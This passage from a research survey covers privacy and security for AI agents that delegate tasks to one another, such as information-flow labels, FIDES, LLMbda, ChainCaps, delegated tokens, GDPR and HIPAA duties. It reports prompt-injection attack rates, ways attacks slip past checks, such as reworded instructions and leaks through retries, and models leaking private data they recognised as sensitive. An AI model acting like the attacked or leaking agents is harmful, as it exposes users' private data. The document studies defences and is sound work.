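The booking might not get past the first hop. The assistant inferred from the private note that only afternoons would work. That conclusion inherits the note's label, so the clinic isn't allowed to receive it.

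Labels can also record whether data is trustworthy. An email from a stranger is untrusted, and so is anything a model writes after reading it. A developer can then require that only trusted data influence a payment, which protects against prompt injection. Much of the experimental evidence on labels for agents concerns these attacks rather than privacy.

### Noninterference

The strictest aim for such a system is noninterference, which means that secret inputs have no effect on what an unauthorised observer sees. Goguen and Meseguer introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). SRI, the research institute whose laboratory developed the theory, still describes it as one of the most influential approaches in computer security.

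A test for noninterference compares two runs of the booking that differ only in the diagnosis, a slipped disc in one and a frozen shoulder in the other. If the eligibility service gets a query about twelve sessions in the first run and six in the second, the diagnosis has interfered, even though neither query mentions it. When a system involves chance, each possible query must have the same probability in both runs. For the diagnosis, this is the same as differential privacy with an epsilon of zero.

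### Connecting two secure systems

Proving noninterference separately for the assistant and the clinic's system may not show that the two are secure when connected. McCullough (1987) began the study of this problem in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property*, and several versions of noninterference turned out to be properties that a combined system can fail to satisfy even when both of its parts satisfy them.

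Suppose agents A and B send each other confidential messages, and A also receives some from patients. The number each agent sends the other is random and equally likely to be odd or even. At the end of the day, each agent publicly reports whether the total number of confidential messages it sent and received was odd or even. Because of the randomness, neither report alone reveals anything about what that agent received. But every message between the two agents counts once in each total, so if one report is "odd" and the other is "even", anyone who reads both knows that patients sent A an odd number of messages. The messages between the agents play the same role as the shared key in the example about leakage bounds.

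This failure requires feedback, meaning that each system's messages can affect what it later receives from the other. Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and also showed a way to connect systems with feedback that preserves it. Delegation normally involves feedback, because the delegating agent waits for the result and acts on it.

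Other researchers looked for stronger properties that hold however systems are connected. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, McCullough (1990) described one called restrictiveness, which holds for a whole collection of connected systems if it holds for each of them. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, compared several alternatives. Generalised noninterference still holds when systems are connected in a one-way chain but not, in general, when later systems feed information back to earlier ones. Separability holds in both cases, but it requires every permitted secret activity to be compatible with every permitted public activity, which is too strict for many uses. For example, a clinic's public price list couldn't affect a patient's confidential bill.

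Mantel (2002) notes in *On the Composition of Secure Systems* that properties like these help when vendors won't reveal how their products work. Organisations using A2A are usually in this situation with each other.

The classic results are hard to apply to language models, though, because they depend only on which behaviours are possible, not on how likely each one is. A reply could count as safe because it is possible under every diagnosis, even if it is 99% likely under one and 1% likely under another. McLean also shows that removing possible behaviours can destroy the property. For example, a system that could output anything satisfies it, but restricting that system to always copy the secret into its public output makes it insecure. So a clinic that replaced its model with a more predictable one couldn't rely on the old proof.

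### FIDES and hidden variables

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to stop labels from blocking so much useful work. Its planner is the model that decides what the agent does next. When a tool returns a value with a stricter label than the planner's context, FIDES stores the value in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. If the planner uses that name in a later tool call, FIDES substitutes the real value and checks its label before making the call.

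With this design, the clinic's insurance-checking agent might see the patient's name, her insurer number and a placeholder called "diagnosis_1". It could query the eligibility service with the name and number. Since the planner never read the diagnosis, the query wouldn't inherit its label and would go through. If the planner added the placeholder to the query, FIDES would block the call.

When the planner needs to know something about a hidden value, it can query a quarantined model, a separate model with no tools, which reads the value and stores its reply in a new variable. A developer can also restrict replies to "yes" or "no", or to a short list, and write a policy that treats such replies more leniently. For example, the patient's assistant could ask whether the private note implies "mornings", "afternoons" or "any time", and the planner would get the answer without seeing the reason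 for it.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It prevents secret values from flowing directly into public ones, but a secret may still influence which steps the agent takes. Suppose the clinic's agent queries the eligibility service only when the patient's diagnosis is one that her policy covers. The query contains just a name and number, but the service can infer from its arrival that she has one of those conditions. The guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through the timing and length of network messages. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would be impractical, because once an agent had used any tool that might read a secret, it could hardly use a tool with publicly visible effects.

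FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings, with attacks hidden in the data. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner using GPT-4o and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either. The table shows how many tasks the planners completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary planner, no checks | Ordinary planner with checks | FIDES with checks |
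|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In three settings, the checks stopped the ordinary planner from completing many tasks, and hidden variables recovered part of the loss. The travel policies allowed most tools even after the planner had read untrusted text, so the checks did little harm there. FIDES did worse there because GPT-4o often misused the variables, but its score rose to 68% with o1, a stronger model from the same period.

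Hiding data can also make a planner guess. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden in variables, and the planner changed the password because one amount was large, without looking at the description.

These tests provide little evidence about keeping personal data private. Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data, and the tested version didn't restrict the quarantined model's replies to fixed formats. The results show how quickly strict labels can stop an agent from working.

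### A theorem for programs that agents write

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a small programming language for agents that addresses leaks through an agent's choice of steps. Every value and conversation in the language has a label. If a program takes a branch because of a secret, everything it does in that branch inherits the secret's label. A query that the clinic sends only for certain diagnoses would therefore carry the diagnosis's label, and a check on outgoing data would block it.

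Even this rule leaves a gap. Garby and colleagues found it in CaMeL, an earlier defence in which a model writes a program and a monitor tracks the labels. Suppose a program sets a public flag to "yes", then changes it to "no" if the patient doesn't take an antidepressant. If she does take one, the change never happens, so the monitor doesn't raise the flag's label. The flag stays public and still reads "yes", which reveals that she takes the drug. LLMbda prevents the equivalent leak by stopping any program that tries to alter a public conversation while acting on a secret.

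Stopping a program can reveal information, because an observer may notice that no result arrived. In CaMeL, ordinary code outside the monitor retries a blocked program, so an attacker could use repeated blocks to extract a whole secret one bit at a time. In LLMbda, the retry loop runs inside the language and is subject to the same rules.

The main theorem allows for this one kind of leak. Take two starting points that look the same to an observer, such as two bookings that differ only in a secret diagnosis. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of each result the observer might see, and let div be the probability that a run never produces a result. Then:

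> Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

Here Δ is half the total difference between the two sets of probabilities. If every run finishes, Δ is zero and the observer learns nothing. If 10% of runs fail to finish under one diagnosis and 20% under the other, Δ is at most 0.15. The computer-checked proof covers every program in the language, including those a model writes during the task, and holds even if the model misbehaves. It doesn't cover how long a run takes, because μ and ν describe only what the run produces.

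LLMbda includes an "endorse" command that relabels untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that using this command can't leak secrets. With the two kinds of label swapped, the same theorem would apply to a command for declassification, which deliberately loosens a confidentiality label. That version would guarantee that declassifying a diagnosis doesn't make untrusted data trusted, but it wouldn't help keep the diagnosis private.

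Garby and colleagues also built an agent in the language and tested it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. The agent first writes a plan and rehearses it on artificial data, so that the plan doesn't inherit restrictive labels from real data. They tried nine attacks per task, three times on each of three models, and the attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, the attacker had replaced the file, and the agent had permission to endorse the file's contents.

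The headline figure overstates what the labels achieved. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the agent's plan would never have called, so it would usually have failed without any label checks. The comparison with CaMeL is more informative about how checks affect task completion. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, the LLMbda agent completed 36 of 48 runs, while CaMeL completed 32 with its checks off and 18 with them on.

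The bank and its files were simulations written in LLMbda. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that they assume all data sources are part of the program, so the theorem doesn't cover what an outside service does with a query.

### Permission laundering

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses "permission laundering" to mean a series of individually permitted steps that together do something forbidden. For example, an agent might read a salary spreadsheet, summarise it and email the summary outside the company.

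ChainCaps gives every value a budget, the set of exits that the value may still use. An exit could be the user's screen, a particular folder or a particular web address. Software between the agent and its MCP tool servers updates the budgets as the agent works:

> B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

The tool *t* turns the inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output *y*, and each value has a budget B. Pass(t) is the widest budget the tool's output may have, and the operator sets it in a manifest, a file that describes what each tool does. If the salary data may go only to the screen, a summary that mixes it with public news may also go only to the screen. A call that sends data out goes ahead only if its exit is in the budget of every value that contributed to the call.

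Jiang and colleagues prove from this rule that if ChainCaps allows data to leave without declassification, every source that contributed to the data originally permitted that exit. The result holds because an intersection can remove exits but never add them.

In the booking example, the theorem would limit the diagnosis to recipients that its original label allowed. The US banking rule on onward sharing only partly achieves this. The theorem's guarantee holds only if every relevant call passes through the software, the manifests are correct and the tool servers are honest. Like FIDES, ChainCaps doesn't cover facts revealed by an agent's choice of steps or by hidden channels.

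Jiang and colleagues ran 82 tasks on five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. In the 56 adversarial tasks, an attack succeeded if restricted data reached, or helped to authorise, an exit outside its budget. Attacks succeeded in 25.2–67.8% of runs without ChainCaps and 0–4.8% with it, depending on the model. With ChainCaps, the agents still completed 96–100% of the 26 ordinary tasks. The remaining failures mostly involved hidden instructions or places the software couldn't monitor, such as a script the agent wrote to run later. These results are more relevant to the privacy problem than the AgentDojo ones because many of the tasks involved restricted data leaving through the wrong exit.

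The manifests mattered a great deal:

| Who wrote the manifests | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| People using a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| People without guidance | 27.3% | 50% |

Poor manifests reduced both security and usefulness. If a clinic forgot to list its text-message company as an outside recipient, its system would leak data even though the theorem was sound.

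The researchers also replayed recorded attacks. ChainCaps blocked 24.4–63.1% of them, compared with 7.7–24.4% for a defence modelled on FIDES. This isn't a fair ranking of the two systems, because the FIDES stand-in gave each value a single level of sensitivity, while Costa and colleagues also describe labels that are sets of readers and combine by intersection, much like ChainCaps budgets. The comparison is better evidence for using labels that name the permitted recipients than for either system.

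### Labels that keep growing

ChainCaps can't track which parts of the context a model used, so it keeps one budget for the entire context and narrows it whenever restricted data enters. It wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult but legitimate tasks. Resetting the budget between tasks cut this to 20%. Without resets, an insurance-checking agent that handled one patient's confidential note might be unable to send anything about the next patient. But a reset is safe only if the old data is gone from both the conversation and shared memory. Otherwise, the agent can send it out under a fresh label.

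Another remedy, which Costa and colleagues describe but didn't use, is to find the messages that influenced a reply and have the model rewrite the reply from those alone. The new reply can have a looser label. This would help with the query that needs only a name and insurer number, but not with "afternoons only", which depends on the private note.

Many tasks have this problem. Garby and colleagues report that another label-based system, TypeGuard, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. Its developers concluded that many of the tasks required data flows that no secure policy would allow. Someone has to declassify data to complete such a task.

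ChainCaps keeps declassification narrow by requiring a signed token that works once, for one exit and for data with one particular history. If the patient approves "afternoons only" for the clinic, an agent can't reuse her approval to send the note itself. But the token proves only that someone approved the release. If her assistant grants approvals on its own, her privacy again depends on a model's judgement about what is appropriate, which the labels were supposed to avoid.

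Rules that automatically release short answers also need care, because the information in those answers adds up. The FIDES label on a yes-or-no value doesn't record how many other such values the agent has already released. A developer would have to add a running total, like the privacy budget in differential privacy.

Labels may also miss facts that someone infers by combining harmless pieces. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to anyone who can adopt only one advanced protection, because it is the only mechanism they reviewed that covers both composition and inference across sessions. It does this by recording which sources contributed to a value. But intersecting the labels isn't enough on its own. In the earlier example of the health insurer, the wellness company was allowed to receive the member's name, the orders and the catalogue entry, so the intersection of the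 three labels still includes the company. The insurer would need another rule that makes the combination more restricted than its parts. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, treats this as a separate authorisation problem, since permission to see two sources doesn't settle whether someone may see what they reveal together.

### When data leaves the system

A label protects data only where software enforces it. If the patient's assistant sends the clinic a labelled diagnosis, the clinic's system has to read the label, copy it to everything derived from the diagnosis and check it whenever data leaves the system. Lahjouji and Colaco mention sticky policies, which attach conditions of use to data as it moves between organisations but don't make the recipient follow them. If the clinic saves the diagnosis in an ordinary database without its label, later agents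 will treat it as unrestricted.

The two organisations also need to agree on what the labels mean. The assistant doesn't know which agents the clinic runs, so it can't list them by name as in the table above. It could write "clinic staff, to arrange treatment", but the clinic would have to decide whether that includes its insurance-checking agent or the company that sends its text messages. The label itself may also reveal information. If a hidden field is marked "psychiatrist only", the clinic can infer that the patient probably has a psychiatrist.

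Restricted credentials could stop the clinic's agents from calling certain services, but the assistant can enforce its own label only at the first hop. Unless it has reason to trust the clinic's system, it should decide what to send assuming that the clinic's suppliers might also receive it.

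## Credentials and legal duties that pass down the chain

The patient's assistant can't enforce a label inside the clinic's system, but credentials and legal duties can apply beyond the first hop. A credential can show each service whom an agent is acting for and what that agent may do. The law can also require each organisation to bind the next one to the same duties.

### How a token records delegation

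OAuth is a widely used system that lets software use an account without the password. An authorisation server gives the software an access token, a credential whose scope lists what the software may do. An agent could delegate by passing on its own token, but the next agent would have all the same rights, and the service receiving the token might be unable to identify the calling agent.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe an alternative, an internet standard with the number RFC 8693. The agent sends the server the token it received and names the service it wants to call and the scope it wants. It can add a second token to identify itself. If the server's policy allows the request, it issues a new token for that service. If everyone in the booking trusted the same server, the tokens might contain:

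| Call | Acting for | Current actor | Earlier actors | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant to scheduling agent | Patient | Patient's assistant | None | Book physiotherapy and check cover |
| Scheduling agent to insurance-checking agent | Patient | Scheduling agent | Patient's assistant | Check cover |
| Insurance-checking agent to eligibility service | Patient | Insurance-checking agent | Scheduling agent, patient's assistant | Look up one policy |

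The standard calls this delegation. It also allows impersonation, in which the token names only the patient. The eligibility service's log would then show the patient checking her own cover, with no sign of an agent.

Even with delegation, the standard requires a service to base its decision on the token's main contents and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The eligibility service therefore couldn't refuse a request just because it had earlier passed through an agent the service distrusts.

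*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, notes that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving or validating the delegation path. It proposes six ways to do so, some of which disclose only part of the chain. Partial disclosure helps privacy, because a token that names a fertility clinic's scheduling agent reveals something about the patient to every later service. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), addresses the lack of a consistent way to represent delegated agents across organisations.

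### Narrowing authority at each hop

RFC 8693 allows but doesn't require a server to give the next agent a narrower token. An agent can also request more access than it needs, because a request for one token with two scopes for two services covers both scopes at both services. An agent that needs to read records at the clinic and check policies at the eligibility service should therefore request two tokens.

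Cancelling authority is harder than granting it because token exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If the patient withdraws her assistant's permission, tokens further down the chain may keep working unless the server can cancel them too. An agent that makes ten calls a second could make 600 more before a one-minute token expires. Tallam cites a proof by Parakhin that limiting the number of times a token can be used caps unauthorised calls however fast the agent works. Neither expiry nor a use limit can recover data an agent has already read.

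Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, makes narrowing compulsory. A central service, which doesn't use a large language model, signs every delegation and refuses any request for more authority than the delegating agent has:

> σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ

Here σᵢ is the set of actions that agent *i* may take, and ⊆ means "is contained in". The last agent can't gain a permission that the first one lacked, however long the chain is. The service also checks each tool call against a list of permitted calls and the result's type against a list of permitted types.

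Narrowing an agent's authority protects privacy mainly by limiting what the agent can fetch. An insurance-checking agent with no authority to open patient files can't take a psychiatric history from one. But this restriction doesn't remove a diagnosis that the scheduling agent has already included in a message.

### When two chains share data

Two chains can interfere with each other even if each one follows the rules. Suppose one chain changes the patient's insurer in her file while another is checking her cover with the old insurer. Under SentinelAgent's composition theorem, both chains remain compliant if they share no data, or only data that neither can change. If they share data that either can change, the central service must detect each relevant change and recheck the affected chains.

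Patil tested 50 pairs of interacting chains. Forty-five were safe without notification of changes, and all 50 were safe with it. The five pairs that were unsafe without notification involved simultaneous changes to shared records about citizens.

The guarantee for shared writable data is weaker than the word "theorem" implies, because it depends partly on a small language classifier. When the service rechecks a chain, it uses the classifier to judge whether the chain's subtask still fits the user's original request. In a separate test, 20 of 23 carefully reworded attacks got past this check. Patil's other support for the guarantee is the description of the mechanism and the 50 tests.

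The theorem is also about authority rather than information. Two chains that share no data could still send their results to the same company, which could combine them as the wellness company did.

In a larger test, SentinelAgent blocked all 150 attacks and none of the 366 legitimate operations. Patil designed both the defence and the benchmark, and acknowledges building each attack so that at least one check could catch it. The results therefore show that the checks work as intended, but provide little evidence about attacks that use only permitted calls and output types.

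### Forbidden combinations of actions

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, guards against permission laundering, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing it outside, by adding a list of forbidden pairs of actions to each agent's authority. At each hop, the system combines the delegating agent's authority with the limits for the next agent's role:

> (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

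R is the set of resources the agent may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the forbidden pairs. The symbol ∪ denotes the union of two sets, which contains everything in either one. Each delegation can therefore remove permissions or add prohibitions, but not the reverse.

Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can cause a prohibited outcome if the list of forbidden pairs is complete, meaning that every such outcome requires at least one pair on the list. Once an agent has taken one action in a pair, the software refuses the other, so no agent can complete the pair. The list must stay fixed during the session, and the software must check actions one at a time, or two agents could each take one action in a pair at the same moment.

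The condition about completeness matters a great deal in practice. Muruaga applied the rules to 544 data-theft cases from the benchmark InjecAgent:

| List of forbidden pairs | Data-theft attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Complete | 0% |
| One pair missing | 39.9% |

Even a complete list depends on someone classifying the tools correctly. In another benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because the classification treated two kinds of data-export tool as ordinary writing. The history also covers only one session, so it misses an agent that reads a file in one session and sends it in the next. An assistant that remembers a patient between weekly bookings could do this by accident.

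Under the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also completed fewer user tasks on AgentDojo. The drop was 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approval for high-impact actions and 13.9 points without it.

### What a permitted message can contain

The insurance-checking agent has to read the patient's diagnosis and then query an outside company. A ban on combining access to confidential data with sending data externally would therefore block the booking. Muruaga's system can lift such a ban when the session's declared purpose requires both actions. But the agent could then put "slipped disc" in its query, because the system doesn't check what a permitted call contains.

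These systems control which actions an agent may take, but not what it writes in a message it is allowed to send. Similarly, SentinelAgent's check on results can confirm that a result has the permitted type "eligibility result", but not that its text contains only what the recipient needs.

Checking the stated purpose doesn't reliably close the gap either. Patil's example is an instruction to "coordinate benefits information with partner agencies", which could mean normal administration or an unauthorised disclosure. The keyword filter missed all eight instructions of this kind. Labels can do better because they restrict the diagnosis itself, regardless of which permitted action carries it.

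### How European law binds subcontractors

Legal duties cover the content of a message as well as permission to send it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A clinic is normally a controller, and a company that runs software for it is a processor.

Under Article 28, that company needs the clinic's prior written authorisation, either specific or general, to hire a subcontractor, or sub-processor. If the authorisation is general, the company must tell the clinic about each planned addition or replacement so that the clinic can object. The company must also impose on the sub-processor the same data protection obligations that it owes the clinic. If the sub-processor fails to meet them, the company remains fully liable to the clinic.

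These duties repeat at every further level, unlike the US banking rule on onward sharing, which stops after one. But compliance at each level depends on someone keeping a promise. A contract can make a company pay damages for sending a diagnosis to the wrong recipient, but it can't prevent the diagnosis from being sent.

GDPR's purpose limitation is close to what Nissenbaum calls a transmission principle. It requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later in a way incompatible with those purposes. If the clinic's text-message company receives a phone number so it can send a reminder, it can't add the number to its own marketing list just because the clinic's agent had permission to share it.

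In October 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, clarified these duties in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)*. The EDPB concluded that a controller should always have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available, whatever the risk. Processors should supply this information without being asked. According to HSF Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend*, the controller also needs a description of the processing that makes clear who is responsible for what.

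The controller should have the final decision on each sub-processor and be able to show that its safeguards are sufficient, as Mondaq's *Developments in data protection law new EDPB guidelines and opinions* explains. How thoroughly the controller checks can depend on the risk. The EDPB opinion isn't legally binding, but Hogan Lovells' *EDPB opinion on controller accountability in sub processing chains* notes that national authorities will consider it in investigations.

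### HIPAA's minimum necessary rule

The US health-privacy law HIPAA requires a similar chain of contracts. It covers health insurers, most healthcare providers, and their "business associates", which are companies that handle health information for them. A business associate must get its subcontractors to accept the same restrictions. Any subcontractor that handles the information also counts as a business associate, so regulators can act against it directly.

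HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule requires reasonable efforts to limit health information to what is necessary for the purpose. It exempts disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment, so it doesn't limit what a referring doctor tells the physiotherapist. The rule does apply when the clinic checks whether insurance will pay. The diagnosis isn't needed to check eligibility, so including it in the query would be hard to justify.

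The rule also applies inside the clinic, which must identify what information each group of staff needs. The clinic's two agents need no contract with each other, because they are legally tools of one organisation. But a clinic could reasonably limit each agent to the access a staff member in the same role would have. This comes close to treating the agents as separate recipients, as contextual integrity does.

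### Who is responsible in a chain assembled at run time

These duties are easiest to apply when an organisation knows its suppliers in advance, but an agent may choose a service during the task. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, guidance that recommends starting with the equivalent human arrangement. If an agent books an employee's trip, the legal analysis should be the same as if an office assistant or an outside travel agency had done so.

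Legal responsibility for an agent, even an autonomous one, stays with the organisation that deploys it and determines its purposes and essential means, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* adds that a company providing agent functions will typically be a processor. But when an agent consults another organisation's records, the exchange may be between two controllers.

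Applied to the booking, the likely roles are:

| Organisation | Under GDPR | Under HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Company behind the patient's assistant | Probably a controller for at least some uses | Usually not covered |
| Clinic | Controller | Covered provider |
| Company running the clinic's agents | Processor | Business associate |
| Model provider hired by that company | Sub-processor | Business associate |
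| Eligibility service | Processor if it works for the clinic, or a controller if it answers from its own records | Business associate if it works for the clinic or insurer |

A real case could differ, since the roles depend on what each company does with the data. If the company running the clinic's agents used diagnoses to develop its own products, it would be a controller for that purpose. The eligibility service's role matters because Article 28 applies only to processors. If the service is a controller, the clinic needs a legal basis for disclosing the data, and the service has its own duties under the GDPR.

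The most difficult requirement is prior authorisation. If the company running the clinic's agents lets them hire any suitable service they find, the clinic cannot object before the data leaves. The practical answer is a list of approved suppliers. An agent can choose among them during a booking but must ask before using anyone else. This makes the chain less flexible, but Article 28 seems to leave little alternative when the new service would be a sub-processor.

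HIPAA creates a similar problem even when no subcontractor is involved. A clinic can set standard limits for routine disclosures, but must review unusual ones individually. An eligibility check with a familiar service can follow the standard limits. If an agent finds a new service that requests a treatment history, the clinic probably needs to review that disclosure individually.

Approving the next company isn't enough if it delegates again. Under A2A, the delegating agent can't see the receiving agent's tools or plan, so the protocol doesn't give the clinic the list of sub-processors that the EDPB expects. Each supplier would have to report its own suppliers and keep the list current. The AEPD warns that a call to an outside tool is already a partial output, which may contain personal data without the user or the controller noticing. Linklaters notes that patients must also be told about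 new recipients.

### Records that would prove compliance

A token can show which agent acted, for whom, and with what authority, but not which personal data it sent. To check a hop, an auditor would also need to know which organisation received which fields and for what purpose, and then compare this with the contract and the list of approved suppliers in force at the time. SentinelAgent can trace an action back to the person who started the chain, but Patil acknowledges that it doesn't yet model consent. The proposed remedy is to add a consent scope to each token, which would narrow along the chain like the rest of the token's authority.

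A log detailed enough to answer these questions would be another copy of the patient's data. The AEPD warns that when one model serves several purposes, its logs collect personal information from all of them. A clinic could instead record that a message contained a diagnosis without recording which diagnosis. That would usually be enough to show that the eligibility service received a field it didn't need, but an auditor couldn't check whether the software had identified the field correctly.

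The log must also be hard to alter. In Muruaga's system, an action can't proceed unless the software can record it, and each entry contains a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the previous entry. Changing an old entry breaks the sequence, but deleting the newest entries doesn't, so someone has to keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere.

When a chain crosses organisations, the main difficulty is joining their separate logs. In an August 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may accept common rules, or agents may interact in an open environment with no central authority. A single booking can involve all three. The clinic controls its own two agents and can agree rules with its eligibility service, but it may know nothing about the patient's assistant.

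Reid and colleagues warn that organisations can misjudge which setting they are in. A clinic that built its booking system for human patients may assume that it controls every agent involved, which is no longer true once a patient sends an agent instead.

They call a leak a "data obligation failure" when data reaches another organisation without its consent terms or confidentiality duties. The sender can't reverse the transfer or control what the recipient's agent does next. Organisations with common rules can reduce the risk by mapping in advance which data will cross between them and agreeing on a joint response to leaks. In an open environment, there may be nobody to make either arrangement.

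For investigations, the framework recommends a shared way to identify agents and a shared log that reveals tampering. Each organisation signs the record of what its own agents did. Reid and colleagues make clear that a signature commits an organisation to its account but doesn't prove that the account is true. If the eligibility service forwards the patient's diagnosis and leaves that out of its record, the signature will still be valid. The framework draws on existing research and industry practice rather than a trial of such a log.

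## Filters and privacy instructions at each hop

Credentials and contracts limit what an agent may do, but the agent still decides what to write in each message. A developer can try to control this by instructing the model to consider privacy before it writes, or by adding software that checks each message before it is sent. The sending organisation can do either without help from the next one.

### Asking the model to reason about the flow

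In *AgentLeak*'s test of defences, a general instruction to protect privacy cut leaks in final outputs from 48% to 19%, but leaks in internal channels only from 31% to 29%. Staab and colleagues gave such an instruction to three models. It changed the share of tasks without a privacy failure by at most 3.2 percentage points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly worse with it.

Models often send private information even when they can identify it as private. In *Privacy in Action*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o correctly classified information as sensitive 98% of the time when asked, yet leaked it in 33% of tasks. The model's written reasoning was nearly all about finishing the task.

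Their remedy, PrivacyChecker, is a prompt that adds a privacy judgement to the task. The model lists every information flow its message would create, using the five parameters of contextual integrity. It then answers yes or no to whether each flow is appropriate, gives a short reason, and writes the message without the refused items. Before querying the eligibility service, the clinic's insurance-checking agent would have to write down that it was about to send a diagnosis to an outside company, and decide whether that was appropriate.

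On the 493 tasks of PrivacyLens, this cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3% and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.1% to 7.3%, with a small loss of helpfulness. Qwen3-14B leaked in 15.9% of tasks when it wrote out its judgement of the flows, and in 30.6% when it had to judge them silently.

Wang and colleagues also built live versions of the tasks, in which two agents exchange emails and call real tools. With OpenAI's o3, the leak rates were:

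| Test | Tools | General privacy instruction | PrivacyChecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared transcripts | 2 | 17.4% | 7.3% |
| Live agents | 2 | 24.3% | 6.7% |
| Prepared transcripts | 3 | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Live agents | 3 | 28.6% | 16.7% |

Live agents leaked more under the general instruction, partly because failed and repeated searches sometimes returned confidential material without the public document the agent needed. PrivacyChecker helped much less with three tools, which Wang and colleagues attribute to flows that the model missed or described ambiguously. But there were only 36 three-tool cases, so the drop from 22.6% to 16.4% amounts to about two cases. The results suggest, but don't establish, that the check weakens as tasks get more complicated. They also provide little evidence about long chains, since no test had more than two agents.

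In 18 of the 36 leaks that remained on the original tasks, DeepSeek-R1 judged an improper flow acceptable. In another 11, it correctly decided to withhold the information but included it anyway. A prompt can't prevent this, because the model that makes the decision also has to carry it out.

Training can have a similar effect to prompting. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes rewarding models for completing tasks with only the appropriate information. This lowered the leak rate of Qwen2.5-14B from 52.9% to 33.9% at almost the same helpfulness, but Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed at about 18%. Like Asif and Amiri's information penalty, this method works only for models the developer can retrain.

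### Splitting the check among agents

A model that has to find private facts, judge them and write a message at the same time may do each job less well. *1-2-3 Check*, by Li, Sun and colleagues, therefore divides the work among three agents. An extractor lists the events in a meeting transcript, a checker sorts them into private and public, and a writer produces the summary. In each test meeting, the participants discuss a secret about a colleague who joins later, along with public details that the colleague should hear. A good summary includes the public details and omits the secret.

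The researchers varied what the writer received. Each cell shows how often the summary leaked the secret, then how often it omitted public information.

| Arrangement | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 23.0% / 12.0% | 29.5% / 23.5% |
| One agent, reasoning step by step | 2.0% / 32.5% | 3.0% / 27.5% |
| Three agents; writer gets public items and transcript | 15.0% / 9.0% | 3.0% / 19.5% |
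| Three agents; writer gets public items only | 15.0% / 8.5% | 9.0% / 26.0% |
| Three agents; writer gets all items, marked private or public, and transcript | 5.0% / 20.0% | 24.0% / 23.5% |
| Three agents; writer gets all items, marked private or public | 8.5% / 10.0% | 13.0% / 23.5% |

Splitting the check among agents usually gave a better balance between leaking private information and omitting public information than using one agent, but the best arrangement depended on the model. Llama did best when the writer received the public items and the transcript, while GPT-4o did best when the writer received only the marked items. With GPT-4o, a single agent that reasoned step by step leaked least, but it also omitted public information in about a third of cases.

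The table also shows that an early mistake can reach the final summary. When GPT-4o's writer received only the "public" items, the secret still appeared in 15.0% of summaries. The writer had no transcript, so those secrets must have come from items that earlier agents had wrongly passed on as public, and the writer could not detect the error.

Omissions also persist from one agent to the next. In a two-agent version with Llama, taking the transcript away from the writer reduced leaks from 6.0% to 0.5% but raised omissions from 20.0% to 47.0%, because the writer couldn't restore what the extractor had left out. In the booking, if the scheduling agent's checker passes the antidepressant note as relevant, the insurance-checking agent may treat it as already approved.

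Li and colleagues recommend using a strong model as the checker. On PrivacyLens, their three-agent arrangements raised the share of actions without a leak by 15–19 percentage points for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with little loss of helpfulness. With o3, the share exceeded 92%, but helpfulness fell below 1.6 out of 3.

### Checking a whole plan before acting

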